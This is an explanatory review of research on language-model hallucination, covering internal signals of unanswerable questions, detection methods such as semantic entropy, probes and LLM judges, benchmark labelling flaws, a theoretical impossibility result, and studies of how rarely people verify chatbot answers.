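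The researchers tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of 1,000 questions, half of them answerable. In one set, the unanswerable questions concern unsolved problems or future events. In another, the accompanying passage does not support an answer to them. In the third, they take several steps to answer, and one of the necessary documents is missing.

The usual measure of how well a score separates two groups is AUROC. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.811, and every model did better than chance on every set. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with averages from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. They also leaned towards declining about 29% of the answerable ones, so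 they were not simply too eager to answer. (Not all of these are false abstentions, because a model might have answered some of them wrongly.)

### Finding the components that matter

Each layer of these models consists mainly of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP sublayer, which processes the information at each token. Every component adds its output to a running total, and the logits come from the final total, so the margin can be split into one contribution per component, plus a constant. Positive contributions push the model towards answering and negative ones towards abstaining.

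One of the questions was whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The data set marks it as unanswerable because it is an open research problem, but Llama 3.2 3B answered yes. Its margin was 7.94. A single MLP sublayer about two-thirds of the way through the model contributed 8.27, and everything else combined contributed about -0.33.

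To find the components that matter across many questions, Nguyen and colleagues first picked 72 to 87 candidates per model whose contributions differed most between answerable and unanswerable questions. They gave each component an adjustable setting, where 1 leaves its output unchanged and 0 removes it. Keeping the model itself fixed, an algorithm adjusted these settings to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. It then continued from there in two separate runs, one that also pushed every setting towards 1 and another that also pushed every setting towards 0.

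The dials of irrelevant components move in the direction of the pressure. A component counts as promoting answers if its dial stays up under downward pressure, and as promoting abstention if its dial stays down under upward pressure. Nguyen and colleagues repeated this from ten random starting points and kept the components that had the same role in at least eight runs.

The resulting circuit, called the Commit-Abstain Circuit, contains a median of 5.2% of a model's components, with a range from 2.0% to 11.8%. Its small size does not seem to come from screening too few candidates, because screening four times as many in three of the models added at most three components to each circuit.

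### An early push and a late correction

Nguyen and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which early components push towards answering and later ones correct this too weakly. Their most direct evidence comes from adding up the contributions layer by layer. Over about the first 80% of the layers, the total leans increasingly towards answering, whether or not the model ends up abstaining. When the model abstains on an unanswerable question, the total then drops sharply. When it answers one, the total keeps rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then drops but not below zero.

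Amplifying components gave similar results. Multiplying the output of the abstaining components by up to 3 cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. In eight of the ten models, multiplying it by 1,000 left the share of unanswerable questions they answered roughly unchanged. Amplifying the answering components in the same way almost eliminated abstentions on answerable questions.

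Removing components produced results that fit the account less well. Without the abstaining components, 17.1% of test questions flipped from abstention to answer and 7.8% flipped the other way, as expected if these components suppress answers. But the whole imbalance came from two models, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4-mini. In the other eight, flips in each direction averaged a little over 9%. Removing the answering components should have increased abstentions, but 31.7% of questions flipped from abstention to answer and only 3.4% flipped the other way.

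The labels are probably the cause. They depend on how a component's contribution differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, not on which way it pushes. Suppose a component pushes towards abstention on unanswerable questions and does nothing on answerable ones. It counts as promoting answers because its contribution is higher on answerable questions, yet removing it would make the model answer more. Nguyen and colleagues give an example of the reverse, a component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It counts as promoting abstention even though it pushes towards answering in both cases, and more strongly on the questions the model should not answer. The layer-by-layer totals do not depend on these labels, so they are better evidence for a late correction.

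### How much the model fails to use

The margin is the model's own inclination to answer, so an AUROC of 0.811 shows only that this inclination tends to be weaker when a question is unanswerable. It does not show that the model ignores information it has. Better evidence of that comes from a small neural network, called a policy, that Nguyen and colleagues trained to decide whether the model should answer. The policy reads the contributions of the circuit's components separately instead of only their sum. The table gives averages for the ten models on questions that the policy did not see in training. The policy's last figure is calculated from the others.

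| Basis for the decision | AUROC | Correct decisions | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the margin | 0.782 | 69.2% | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Trained policy | 0.864 | 81.4% | 12.7% | about 24.5% |

The rise in AUROC is the most informative result, because changing the margin's cutoff could not produce it. The components contain information about whether a question is answerable, and some of it is lost when the model adds them up. The same kind of network, trained on random components from outside the circuit, decided correctly 69.4% of the time, hardly better than the margin. A linear classifier trained on the circuit reached 79.8%, so most of the extra information is easy to extract.

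Models therefore carry a signal that they don't use, but this explains only some of the errors. Most of the policy's gain came from answerable questions that the models had been declining. The policy still answered about a quarter of the unanswerable questions, only five percentage points fewer than before. It was also trained on labelled examples from the same three question sets. On two sets it had not been trained on, it was more accurate than the margin by an average of 6.9 points, compared with 12.2 on the original three.

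### How far the finding reaches

The core case of hallucination is a wrong answer to a question that has a right one, such as a stranger's birthday, and Nguyen and colleagues did not study it. Their 27% is also not a hallucination rate, because an answer to a question marked unanswerable is not always false. One answer, from Llama, was that data sharing and patient engagement can improve the monitoring of multiple sclerosis, which is hardly a fabrication. Another example pairs a passage in which many of Labour's key figures lose their seats in a Scottish election with a question about whose key figures returned to parliament. Ministral 3B answered that Labour's did not return, which is close to what the passage states.

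The signal might also come from a question's wording rather than from anything like self-knowledge. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested this with classifiers that predicted whether a model would abstain or answer wrongly. Some used the model's internal state, and others used only features of the question, such as its words, length and subject. The internal state added 16.3 points of accuracy for Gemma 2 2B, 7.4 for Qwen3-1.7B, and 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B, though the Llama gain is within the noise.

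So the internal state usually added something, but Qwen's abstentions still followed an obvious cue. All 147 were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly every such question named a year. Qwen never abstained on questions about obscure older facts, although it got two-thirds of them wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues did not compare their policy with a classifier that saw only the question. Their results for missing documents are still reassuring, because the wording of those questions should reveal little about whether they can be answered. The margin's average AUROC was 0.858 on those questions, higher than on either of the other sets.

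A model that starts to abstain may still go on to answer. When Kazei pushed Qwen's internal state towards declining, the model opened every reply with a typical abstention phrase, but only about a third of the replies ended as abstentions, and the rest went back to giving an answer. Shifting the margin towards abstention may therefore prevent fewer hallucinations than the openings of the replies suggest.

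All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the policy experiment on models with 27 and 35 billion parameters and found similar gains. But leading models often reason at length before they reply, and a margin measured before the first token can't reflect uncertainty that arises during that reasoning.

Some errors show little internal sign of missing knowledge. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had two models complete 12,293 factual statements, then blocked the information coming from the name in each statement to see how much the answer depended on it. When a model gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, the answer comes from a real association between Obama and Chicago, so blocking his name has a large effect. Blocking the name has little effect when a model gives Portland as the birthplace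 of the obscure Brenda Johnston, because that answer is a guess based on the form of the sentence.

Inside the model, errors like the Obama one closely resemble correct recall, so they are hard for software to detect. They made up 16% of Llama 3 8B's errors overall, but about 29% for the subjects with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages. They are also harder to train away. After training on errors like Chicago, the model declined to answer only 33% of new questions of that kind, compared with 82% for guesses like Portland after separate training on those.

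A model can be confident in a wrong answer even when it is able to give the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues took questions that a model consistently answered correctly and asked them again after a harmless preamble, such as a childlike request for help with a school project. Some of the answers became wrong, and in 10% to 40% of these errors the model's certainty was above the level that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

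Post-training made Mistral 7B more certain of its errors. In the base version, about a fifth of the errors began with a token that had a probability of at least 0.5. In the post-trained version, about a fifth began with one at 0.9 or more. Greater size did not reduce certainty in the Gemma models, where the 27-billion-parameter version was at least as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter one. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty from the models' outputs, so the internal states could still contain some sign of the error.

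## Why software misses hallucinations

A detector is software that labels a model's statements as likely true or likely false. It has no direct access to the truth, so it uses a substitute, such as the model's other answers to the same question, the model's internal activity, a second model's assessment, or a set of documents. Each substitute misses different errors.

At a given setting, a detector's recall is the share of false statements it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of true statements it flags. A more sensitive setting raises both. AUROC summarises performance across all settings, and a score of 0.5 again means no better than chance.

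### Agreement across repeated answers

A model that has learned a fact should give the same answer each time, whereas its guesses should vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measurement. The model answers a question ten times, with some randomness. A second language model compares the answers and puts two in the same group only if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The semantic entropy is then:

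SE = −Σ P(Cᵢ) ln P(Cᵢ)

P(Cᵢ) is the probability of group i, and the sum runs over all the groups. The standard version calculates these probabilities from the model's token probabilities. A simpler version, which performs about as well, uses the share of the ten answers that fall in each group.

One of their examples is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. If six of ten answers were G12C and four were G12D, the semantic entropy would be −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings, as might happen if the model were asked for a stranger's birthday, would give 2.30. The detector flags any answer whose entropy is above a chosen threshold.

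Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy calculated from the exact wording, without grouping answers by meaning, averaged 0.691 because it treats every rephrasing as a disagreement. Grouping can also go wrong. When a model dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service to "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the software put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

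Long answers need more preparation before software can compare them, because two biographies of the same person may differ only because one covers the family and the other the career. Farquhar and colleagues had software split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. Comparing the answers detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

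### Errors that a model repeats

A model can give the same wrong answer every time, so agreement among its answers doesn't show that they are correct. If a model named Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace ten times out of ten, its semantic entropy would be 0, the same as if it had said Honolulu every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They claim to detect only confabulations, which they define as errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed.

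Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) measured how many errors escape this way in *HACK*. As in their earlier study of confident errors, they produced wrong answers by rewording questions that a model could answer correctly. A detector that measured certainty by semantic entropy, set at the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones, would have missed between 15% and 31% of the errors made by three post-trained models, because those errors were on the certain side of the threshold.

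These percentages cover only errors on facts that the model knew, not all hallucinations. In the earlier study, Simhi and colleagues found that a model tends to repeat the same confident errors in different settings, so more samples would not expose them. A different model might expose them, because the errors that two models made on facts they both knew overlapped little. The similarity was between 0.09 and 0.16 on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap).

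### Reading the model's activations

A model's internal state can contain signs of trouble that don't appear in its answers. For example, Nguyen and colleagues found internal signals that a question is unanswerable. Activation-based detectors are designed to read such signals directly, without generating extra answers.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built a detector that works while the model is writing. They looked for invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, because these occupy identifiable tokens in the text. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web for each entity in thousands of long answers and labelled it as supported or not. The researchers used these labels to train a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's internal state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts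 the total into a probability. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens. A stronger version also trains small additions to the model, called LoRA adapters.

The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. LongFact contains requests for long factual answers, HealthBench contains medical requests that were not in the probes' training data, and TriviaQA contains short trivia questions. Recall is measured at a false-positive rate of 10%.

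| Questions | Semantic entropy: AUROC, recall | Linear probe: AUROC, recall | Probe with adapters: AUROC, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.71, 39% | 0.87, 65% | 0.90, 72% |
| HealthBench | 0.60, 26% | 0.87, 65% | 0.91, 71% |
| TriviaQA | 0.81, 55% | 0.95, 86% | 0.98, 95% |

Semantic entropy loses much of its value on long text, while the probes lose less. The best probe still misses more than a quarter of the invented entities in long answers, and Obeso and colleagues consider this performance insufficient for practical use. The scores are also only as reliable as Claude's labels, which matched a human annotator's in 84% of 50 cases.

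The probe focuses on entities, so it can miss false claims about how real entities are related. In "Marie Curie was born in Paris", the person and the city are both real, and only the relationship between them is false. The probe was not designed to catch errors of this kind, though it can catch some because the labels sometimes cover whole phrases.

Probes may also be less accurate on text from better models. A probe attached to one model can be used on text written by another, and its AUROC usually falls by only 0.02 to 0.04. Much of the signal therefore seems to come from features of the text that any model can pick up, and less from the writing model's internal uncertainty. But every probe did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones. Obeso and colleagues suggest that larger models produce correct facts that smaller models haven't learned and so can't recognise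 as correct.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), a broader comparison of 22 detectors, most of which read internal states, found more mixed results. On HaluBench, a set of freely generated answers on several subjects, two probes trained on labelled examples reached an AUROC of about 0.91, while methods that used no labels were close to chance (0.5). On RAGTruth, where models answer from supplied documents, all 22 scored between 0.43 and 0.57. The paper warrants some caution because its references include placeholders such as "Survey Authors". The errors in RAGTruth are also still detectable, since a model that compares the answer with the documents does considerably better than chance.

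### A second model as judge

The simplest detector to build is a prompt for a language model to judge an answer, given the question and often a reference answer. Researchers also use these judges to produce many of the labels for testing other detectors, so the judges' mistakes carry over into those tests.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) compared seven judges with human labels on 900 answers from three small models. Every judge saw the reference answers. The human annotators counted an answer as hallucinated if it contradicted the reference or contained a false specific claim. They labeled 401 answers as hallucinated and the other 499 as acceptable.

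The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. With one version, the software had to judge whether the answer was faithful to the reference, and with another, whether it was factually correct. These judgments differ when a correct answer adds a true detail that is not in the reference. If the reference is "Portugal" and the answer is "Portugal, whose capital is Lisbon", the detail about Lisbon is true, but the reference does not support it.

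With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 381 of the 499 acceptable answers (76%). With the correctness prompt, it wrongly flagged 76 of them (15%) and missed 47 of the 401 hallucinated answers (12%). Claude Opus 4.7 was much less sensitive to the change, wrongly flagging 17% with the faithfulness prompt and 11% with the correctness prompt. Making the prompts longer or more structured had no detectable effect, so the difference seems to come from the criterion itself. The weakest judge, Llama 3 8B, made the opposite error with the correctness prompt, missing most of the hallucinations.

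Even the better judges agreed with the human labels less than a second human annotator did. These conditions were favourable because the judges had reference answers, which a user asking a chatbot a question rarely has. Without one, the judge must rely on what it learned in training, and it may lack the same facts as the model it is judging.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested judges that have no reference answer to check against. They had Qwen3-14B answer trivia questions and then estimate how likely each answer was to be true. The software showed an answer only if that estimate, adjusted using a separate set of questions, was high enough. It showed answers to 20.2% of TriviaQA questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. They then trained a separate copy of the model as a judge, using 8,000 answers labelled right or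 wrong. With this judge, the software showed answers to 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong.

The gain did not carry over well to NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches. Under a scoring rule that penalised mistakes, the trained judge beat the untrained one there but scored worse than a program that never answered. Terven and colleagues had trained and adjusted the judge only on TriviaQA. They graded answers by exact match, which can reject a right answer in an unexpected form, but a partial human check of the TriviaQA results supported the improvement on that set.

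### Checking claims against documents

Documents can supply the facts that a judge lacks. In the full procedure, software splits an answer into individual claims, searches for evidence for each one, and has a language model decide whether the evidence supports it. This is slow and expensive because one sentence can contain many claims that each need several searches. If the answer was written from supplied documents, the software can skip the search and only has to compare the answer with those documents.

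Even this comparison is hard. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers from three models, with source documents of up to 94,000 characters. Human annotators labelled each sentence, and an answer counted as hallucinated if any sentence contradicted the documents or had no basis in them. The table shows results for three detectors on this set and on the question-answering part of RAGTruth. Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are correct.

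| Detector | RAGTruth: precision, recall | TRIVIA+: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, an agreement method, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21%, 92% | 63%, 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 48%, 86% | 60%, 82% |
| Mistral 7B trained on labelled answers | 64%, 70% | 58%, 77% |

Researchers often combine precision and recall into one score, F1, which is high only if both are high. No detector reached 0.7 on either set. All of them did worse on documents over 5,000 characters than on those under 1,000. The judge's F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.62, and the trained detector's fell from 0.73 to 0.50. Even individual human annotators were right only about 77% of the time, so Chen and colleagues combined several annotators' labels for each answer.

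Searching the web lets software check more facts, but the search itself can fail. Obeso and colleagues used Claude with web search to label their training data. To test this system, they planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities they had left unchanged. The facts came from Wikipedia, so evidence for them should be unusually easy to find.

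Part of the difficulty is deciding how to treat a claim when a search finds no evidence for it. Obeso and colleagues treated entities with insufficient evidence as hallucinated, which catches inventions but also penalises facts that are hard to find. Valjakka and colleagues saw an extreme form of the same problem when they tested a small model trained to decide whether one text implies another. They had it flag every answer that the reference did not imply. It missed only 6 of the 401 hallucinated answers but wrongly flagged 468 of the 499 acceptable ones.

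### Flawed scoring made detectors look better

To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are false. Labelling thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so many studies used ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words an answer shares with a reference answer in the same order. They typically labelled an answer as hallucinated if it scored below a threshold such as 0.3.

Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model replies, "The capital of France is the city of Paris". Only one of the nine words matches, so the score is 0.2 and the right answer counts as a hallucination. If the reference is "1 October 1998" and the model replies "1 October 1988", two of the three words match. The score is 0.67, and the wrong answer counts as correct.

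ROUGE-L penalises long answers, so a detector that merely responds to length will appear to detect hallucinations. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) retested several detectors with labels from GPT-4o mini, which agreed with human annotators far more often than ROUGE-L did. The score for perplexity, a measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, fell the most. On Mistral 7B's answers to NQ-Open, its AUROC dropped by 31%, from 0.852 to 0.584. (The paper reports a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower score.) Simple measures of answer length matched or beat some of the more sophisticated detectors.

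With better labels, semantic entropy's score fell from 0.836 to 0.729 in the same test, but rose from 0.769 to 0.832 on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to TriviaQA. Its average across three question sets was 0.760 for Llama and 0.712 for Mistral, somewhat below the 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues reported for older models.

Tests that use artificial errors can also overstate how well a detector works. For HaluEval, a widely used test set, researchers instructed a language model to write wrong answers. Chen and colleagues found that a trained detector reached an F1 of 0.996 on it, but the same kind of detector stayed below 0.7 on errors models had made naturally. Hussain and Kantarcioglu reported an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval for a baseline that compared only the wording of the answers. A detector can evidently do well on this set by recognising the style of deliberately wrong answers. For the same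 reason, planted errors may have made the web search look better than it is.

Using one judge to grade another also inflates scores. Chen and colleagues labelled TRIVIA+ a second time with a commercial language model. A judge whose prompt included a few worked examples had an F1 of 0.929 against these labels, but the same verdicts scored only 0.692 against the human labels. The two models had made many of the same mistakes, which were counted as correct when one model's labels were used to grade the other.

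Test sets also define hallucination differently and label different units, from a few words to a whole answer. Belikova and Rykov (2026) therefore argue in *Mycelium* that a detector's score is meaningful only in relation to the test that produced it.

### What true examples cannot teach

A detector trained only on true statements has difficulty distinguishing false claims from true ones it hasn't seen. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues proved in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) that this can make detection impossible.

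Their proof uses a numbered list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. One of them is the actual world, but the detector is not told which. It receives the true statements one by one, in any order, and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. After each one it receives, it outputs a judgement on whether the model ever produces a falsehood. The detector succeeds if, for every possible actual world, order of statements and model, its judgements are all correct from some point onwards.

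Karbasi and colleagues prove that such a detector exists only if some algorithm could identify the actual world from the same true statements. Computer scientists have studied that problem since the 1960s, and it is unsolvable for most collections of worlds.

For example, suppose a model produces every statement in an infinite set, and either all of the statements are true or exactly one is false.

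1. If every statement is true, the detector must at some point declare the model free of hallucinations, although it has seen only a finite number of statements.
2. An adversary who controls the order now holds back one unseen statement and supplies the others. This looks exactly like a world in which the missing statement is false, so the detector must eventually declare that the model hallucinates.
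3. The adversary then releases that statement and holds back another, and the process repeats.

Every statement eventually appears, so all of them are true and the model never hallucinates. Yet the detector changes its verdict forever. (The paper's own illustration, in which the true statements are the multiples of an unknown number, does not work. The number itself must eventually appear in the list, and since it is the smallest multiple, it reveals which set is the right one. This does not affect the theorem.)

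Detection becomes possible when the detector also receives false statements labelled as false. Suppose it receives every possible statement, one by one, each marked true or false. It can then check whether the model produces any statement marked false, and declare that the model hallucinates as soon as it finds one. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for every collection of worlds that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

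Neither result is much of a guide to how well a practical detector can perform. Both concern whether a model ever hallucinates, not which of its statements are false, and they allow a detector any finite amount of time to reach the correct verdict. The positive result also assumes that every falsehood eventually appears with a label, so the detector never has to judge a claim it hasn't seen. The impossibility result applies to a detector that must always be right in the end, while a useful one only has to be right often. In practice too, detection is hard because a claim's absence from a collection of truths is weak evidence that it is false. The theorem is therefore consistent with probes trained on labelled errors doing better than methods without labels, but it can't show how many labels are enough.

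### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. A detector catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. This is better than any result above for long answers, where the best probe caught 72% at the same false-positive rate. The detector flags 40 of the 50 false claims and 95 of the 950 true ones, so only about 30% of its 135 flags are correct, and it misses 10 false claims.

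In general, if a share b of claims is false, r is the detector's recall and f is its false-positive rate, then:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

As b falls, most flags end up on true claims, even though the detector has not changed. In the table, recall stays at 80% and the false-positive rate at 10% while the model improves. The last column shows how low the false-positive rate would have to be for half the flags to be right.

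| False claims per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | True claims flagged | Flags that are right | False-positive rate needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 99 | 7% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 99.9 | 0.8% | 0.08% |

Improving the model still helps, since missed falsehoods fall from 10 to 2 and then to less than 1. The detector is also useful at every stage. In the first row, 5% of all claims are false, but only 1.2% of the unflagged ones are (10 of 865). The flags become less informative, however, as the model improves. In the first row, a user who checked every flagged claim would look up about three for each error found, compared with 13 in the second row and 126 in the third.

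AUROC does not show this because, unlike precision, it does not depend on how common false claims are. The results of Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect on precision. Their figures imply that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as a judge, wrongly flagged about 20% of the acceptable answers in RAGTruth and 29% in TRIVIA+. Yet its flags were right more often on TRIVIA+, 60% of the time against 48%, because hallucinated answers were about twice as common there. Test sets in which a third or half of the answers are false will therefore overstate how far a user can trust a flag on an answer from a model that is usually right.

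The table probably overstates how well detection works on better models, because it assumes that their errors are as easy to catch as those of weaker models. If training first removes the errors that vary from one answer to the next, a larger share of the remaining errors will be stable ones, which agreement methods miss. The probes that Obeso and colleagues tested were already weaker on text from larger models. If recall in the second row fell to 50%, only 5 of the detector's 104 flags would be correct, which is less than 5%.

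Combining detectors can help if they make different mistakes. Suppose two detectors each catch 80% of false claims and wrongly flag 10% of true ones, their errors are independent, and the software flags only claims that both detectors flag. With 50 false claims in 1,000, it would raise about 42 flags, of which 32 would be right, but it would miss 18 false claims instead of the 10 that one detector would miss. Detectors that are language models trained on much the same text are unlikely to be that independent.

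## Why readers miss hallucinations

If no software has flagged a false statement, it is up to the reader to catch it. Readers who know the subject may notice the error, and others can look the claim up. Readers who do neither have to judge by how the text reads, and a hallucination reads much like a correct answer.

### The cues that readers use

According to a psychological theory called the heuristic-systematic model, people examine a message closely only when they are motivated and have the mental capacity to do so. Otherwise, as Nahar, Lee and colleagues explain in *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), they judge it by simple cues, such as its length or the attractiveness of its source. Fluent writing, specific detail, an assured tone and citations can also act as cues.

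Fluency, specific figures and a confident tone are useful cues with human writers because they usually take knowledge or effort to produce. Someone who knew nothing about coal would struggle to write three fluent paragraphs on the heating value of coke. They would probably keep the answer short, leave out the figures and add "I think". A language model learns the style of expert writing far more thoroughly than any single fact, so it can write in that style even when it hasn't learned the fact.

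A model can produce the cues that readers take as evidence of knowledge even when it is guessing. It can write a thousand words about a guess as easily as ten, and its tone may become more confident during post-training. A made-up value of 28.0 million Btu per short ton is as precise as the correct 24.8. Citations follow a fixed format, so a model can fill one in with a plausible title, author and year.

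*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reviews experiments in which people trusted fluent, well-structured answers more, whether or not they were accurate. References also raised trust, even when they were fabricated or irrelevant, but trust typically fell once people looked the references up. In a 2024 study by Klingbeil and colleagues, fluent and professional-sounding falsehoods were the most likely to mislead.

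*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) examines the gap between a model's confidence in its answers and people's confidence in them. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they saw the models' default explanations, according to the summary in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). If a model is 95% sure of one answer and 60% sure of another but explains both in the same assured prose, the reader can't tell which answer is more likely to be wrong.

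Asking a chatbot the same question again may reveal that it was guessing, because the answer may change. Semantic entropy measures this variation. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported asking leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff scored the answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID. Many answers were accurate. The most common problems included outdated information and rules for one part of the UK that chatbots presented as applying everywhere, but in a handful of cases a chatbot clearly gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

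Someone who asks a question only once can't know that the answer would be different the next day. People do seem to take inconsistency into account when they can see it. In a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues (also summarised by Palod and colleagues), inconsistencies and sources made people rely less on wrong answers, while explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers.

### How seldom people check

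A widely repeated figure is that 66% of employees rely on AI output without checking its accuracy. Ryser and colleagues cite it from Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. The researchers surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). Desmarais (2025), covering the survey for Euronews, wrote that most employees admit they don't fact-check AI results before using them at work. The 66% is a share of employees, not of answers, so it doesn't measure how often those employees skip the check.

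Another common claim is that fewer than a third of users regularly verify what AI produces. It comes from EY (2025), another consultancy, which surveyed 15,060 people in 15 countries at about the same time. The survey question was broader than the claim suggests. The Decoder's *Americans are among the least likely to review or edit AI-generated output* reports that 31% of respondents worldwide, and 24% in the United States, said they review AI-generated texts, images or translations, and that 19% said they edit them. People can review a picture or a translation without checking any facts, so the share who check facts could be lower.

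A survey by Ryser and colleagues of 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, was more reassuring. Of those who used language models, 38% said they always verify the information, 51% selectively and 11% never. The researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, which probably attracted unusually careful users. Some people also contradicted themselves, saying that they always verify and then that they rely on the model's summaries without checking them.

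The selective checkers matter most, because they are the largest group and their rules for when to check vary in quality. Some check when a mistake would have serious consequences, which is sensible. Others wait for a warning sign, like the participant who wrote, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". This rule catches obvious errors but misses hallucinations, which by definition are plausible.

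Watching people is more informative than asking them. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, observed 16 academic researchers for half an hour each as they used chatbots for their own work. The participants did not know beforehand that the study was about verification. None of the Gemini users used its built-in function for double-checking an answer. The tools also made checking harder than necessary. ChatGPT and Perplexity listed more sources than they cited in the text, and ChatGPT sometimes gave no references.

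### Judging an answer with no way to check it

Palod and colleagues tested whether an explanation helps people who can't verify an answer themselves. They recruited 125 high-school graduates, who had studied enough science to follow an argument but were unlikely to solve the problems themselves. The problems came from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. One was to find the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2, given four possible answers.

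Each participant saw eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement on top of a fixed payment.

The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw the reasoning trace, the long text that the model writes while working towards an answer. A third saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what leading chatbots display. The fourth group saw text from a second model that was told to explain why the answer was correct, whether or not it was. The last group saw that model's arguments for and against the answer.

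| What participants saw | Correct judgements | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 53.8% | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 60.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of trace | 56.2% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and argument for it | 58.3% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they did little better than chance at judging whether it was correct. No form of explanation raised the share of correct judgements by more than seven percentage points, and in four of the five conditions people accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

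Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their numbers don't support this for traces. If a trace were merely persuasive, people who saw it would have accepted more answers of both kinds. Instead, they accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and the same share of the wrong ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was 21 points with either a trace or a two-sided explanation, compared with 6 for the answer alone.

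The conclusion fits the one-sided argument better, since people who saw that argument accepted more wrong answers than any other group, though their acceptance of right answers rose by much more. The paper also states that only the two-sided version led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did, but the summary did both too, by smaller margins.

People given the two-sided version made as many mistakes as the group that saw the trace, but they accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected more right ones. That is an improvement if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

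All these differences are uncertain. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements, so chance alone could easily move it by 10 points, and the paper's main results include no significance tests. Chance could easily explain the two-sided version's seven-point advantage on wrong answers, and the trace's 15-point effect on right answers is borderline.

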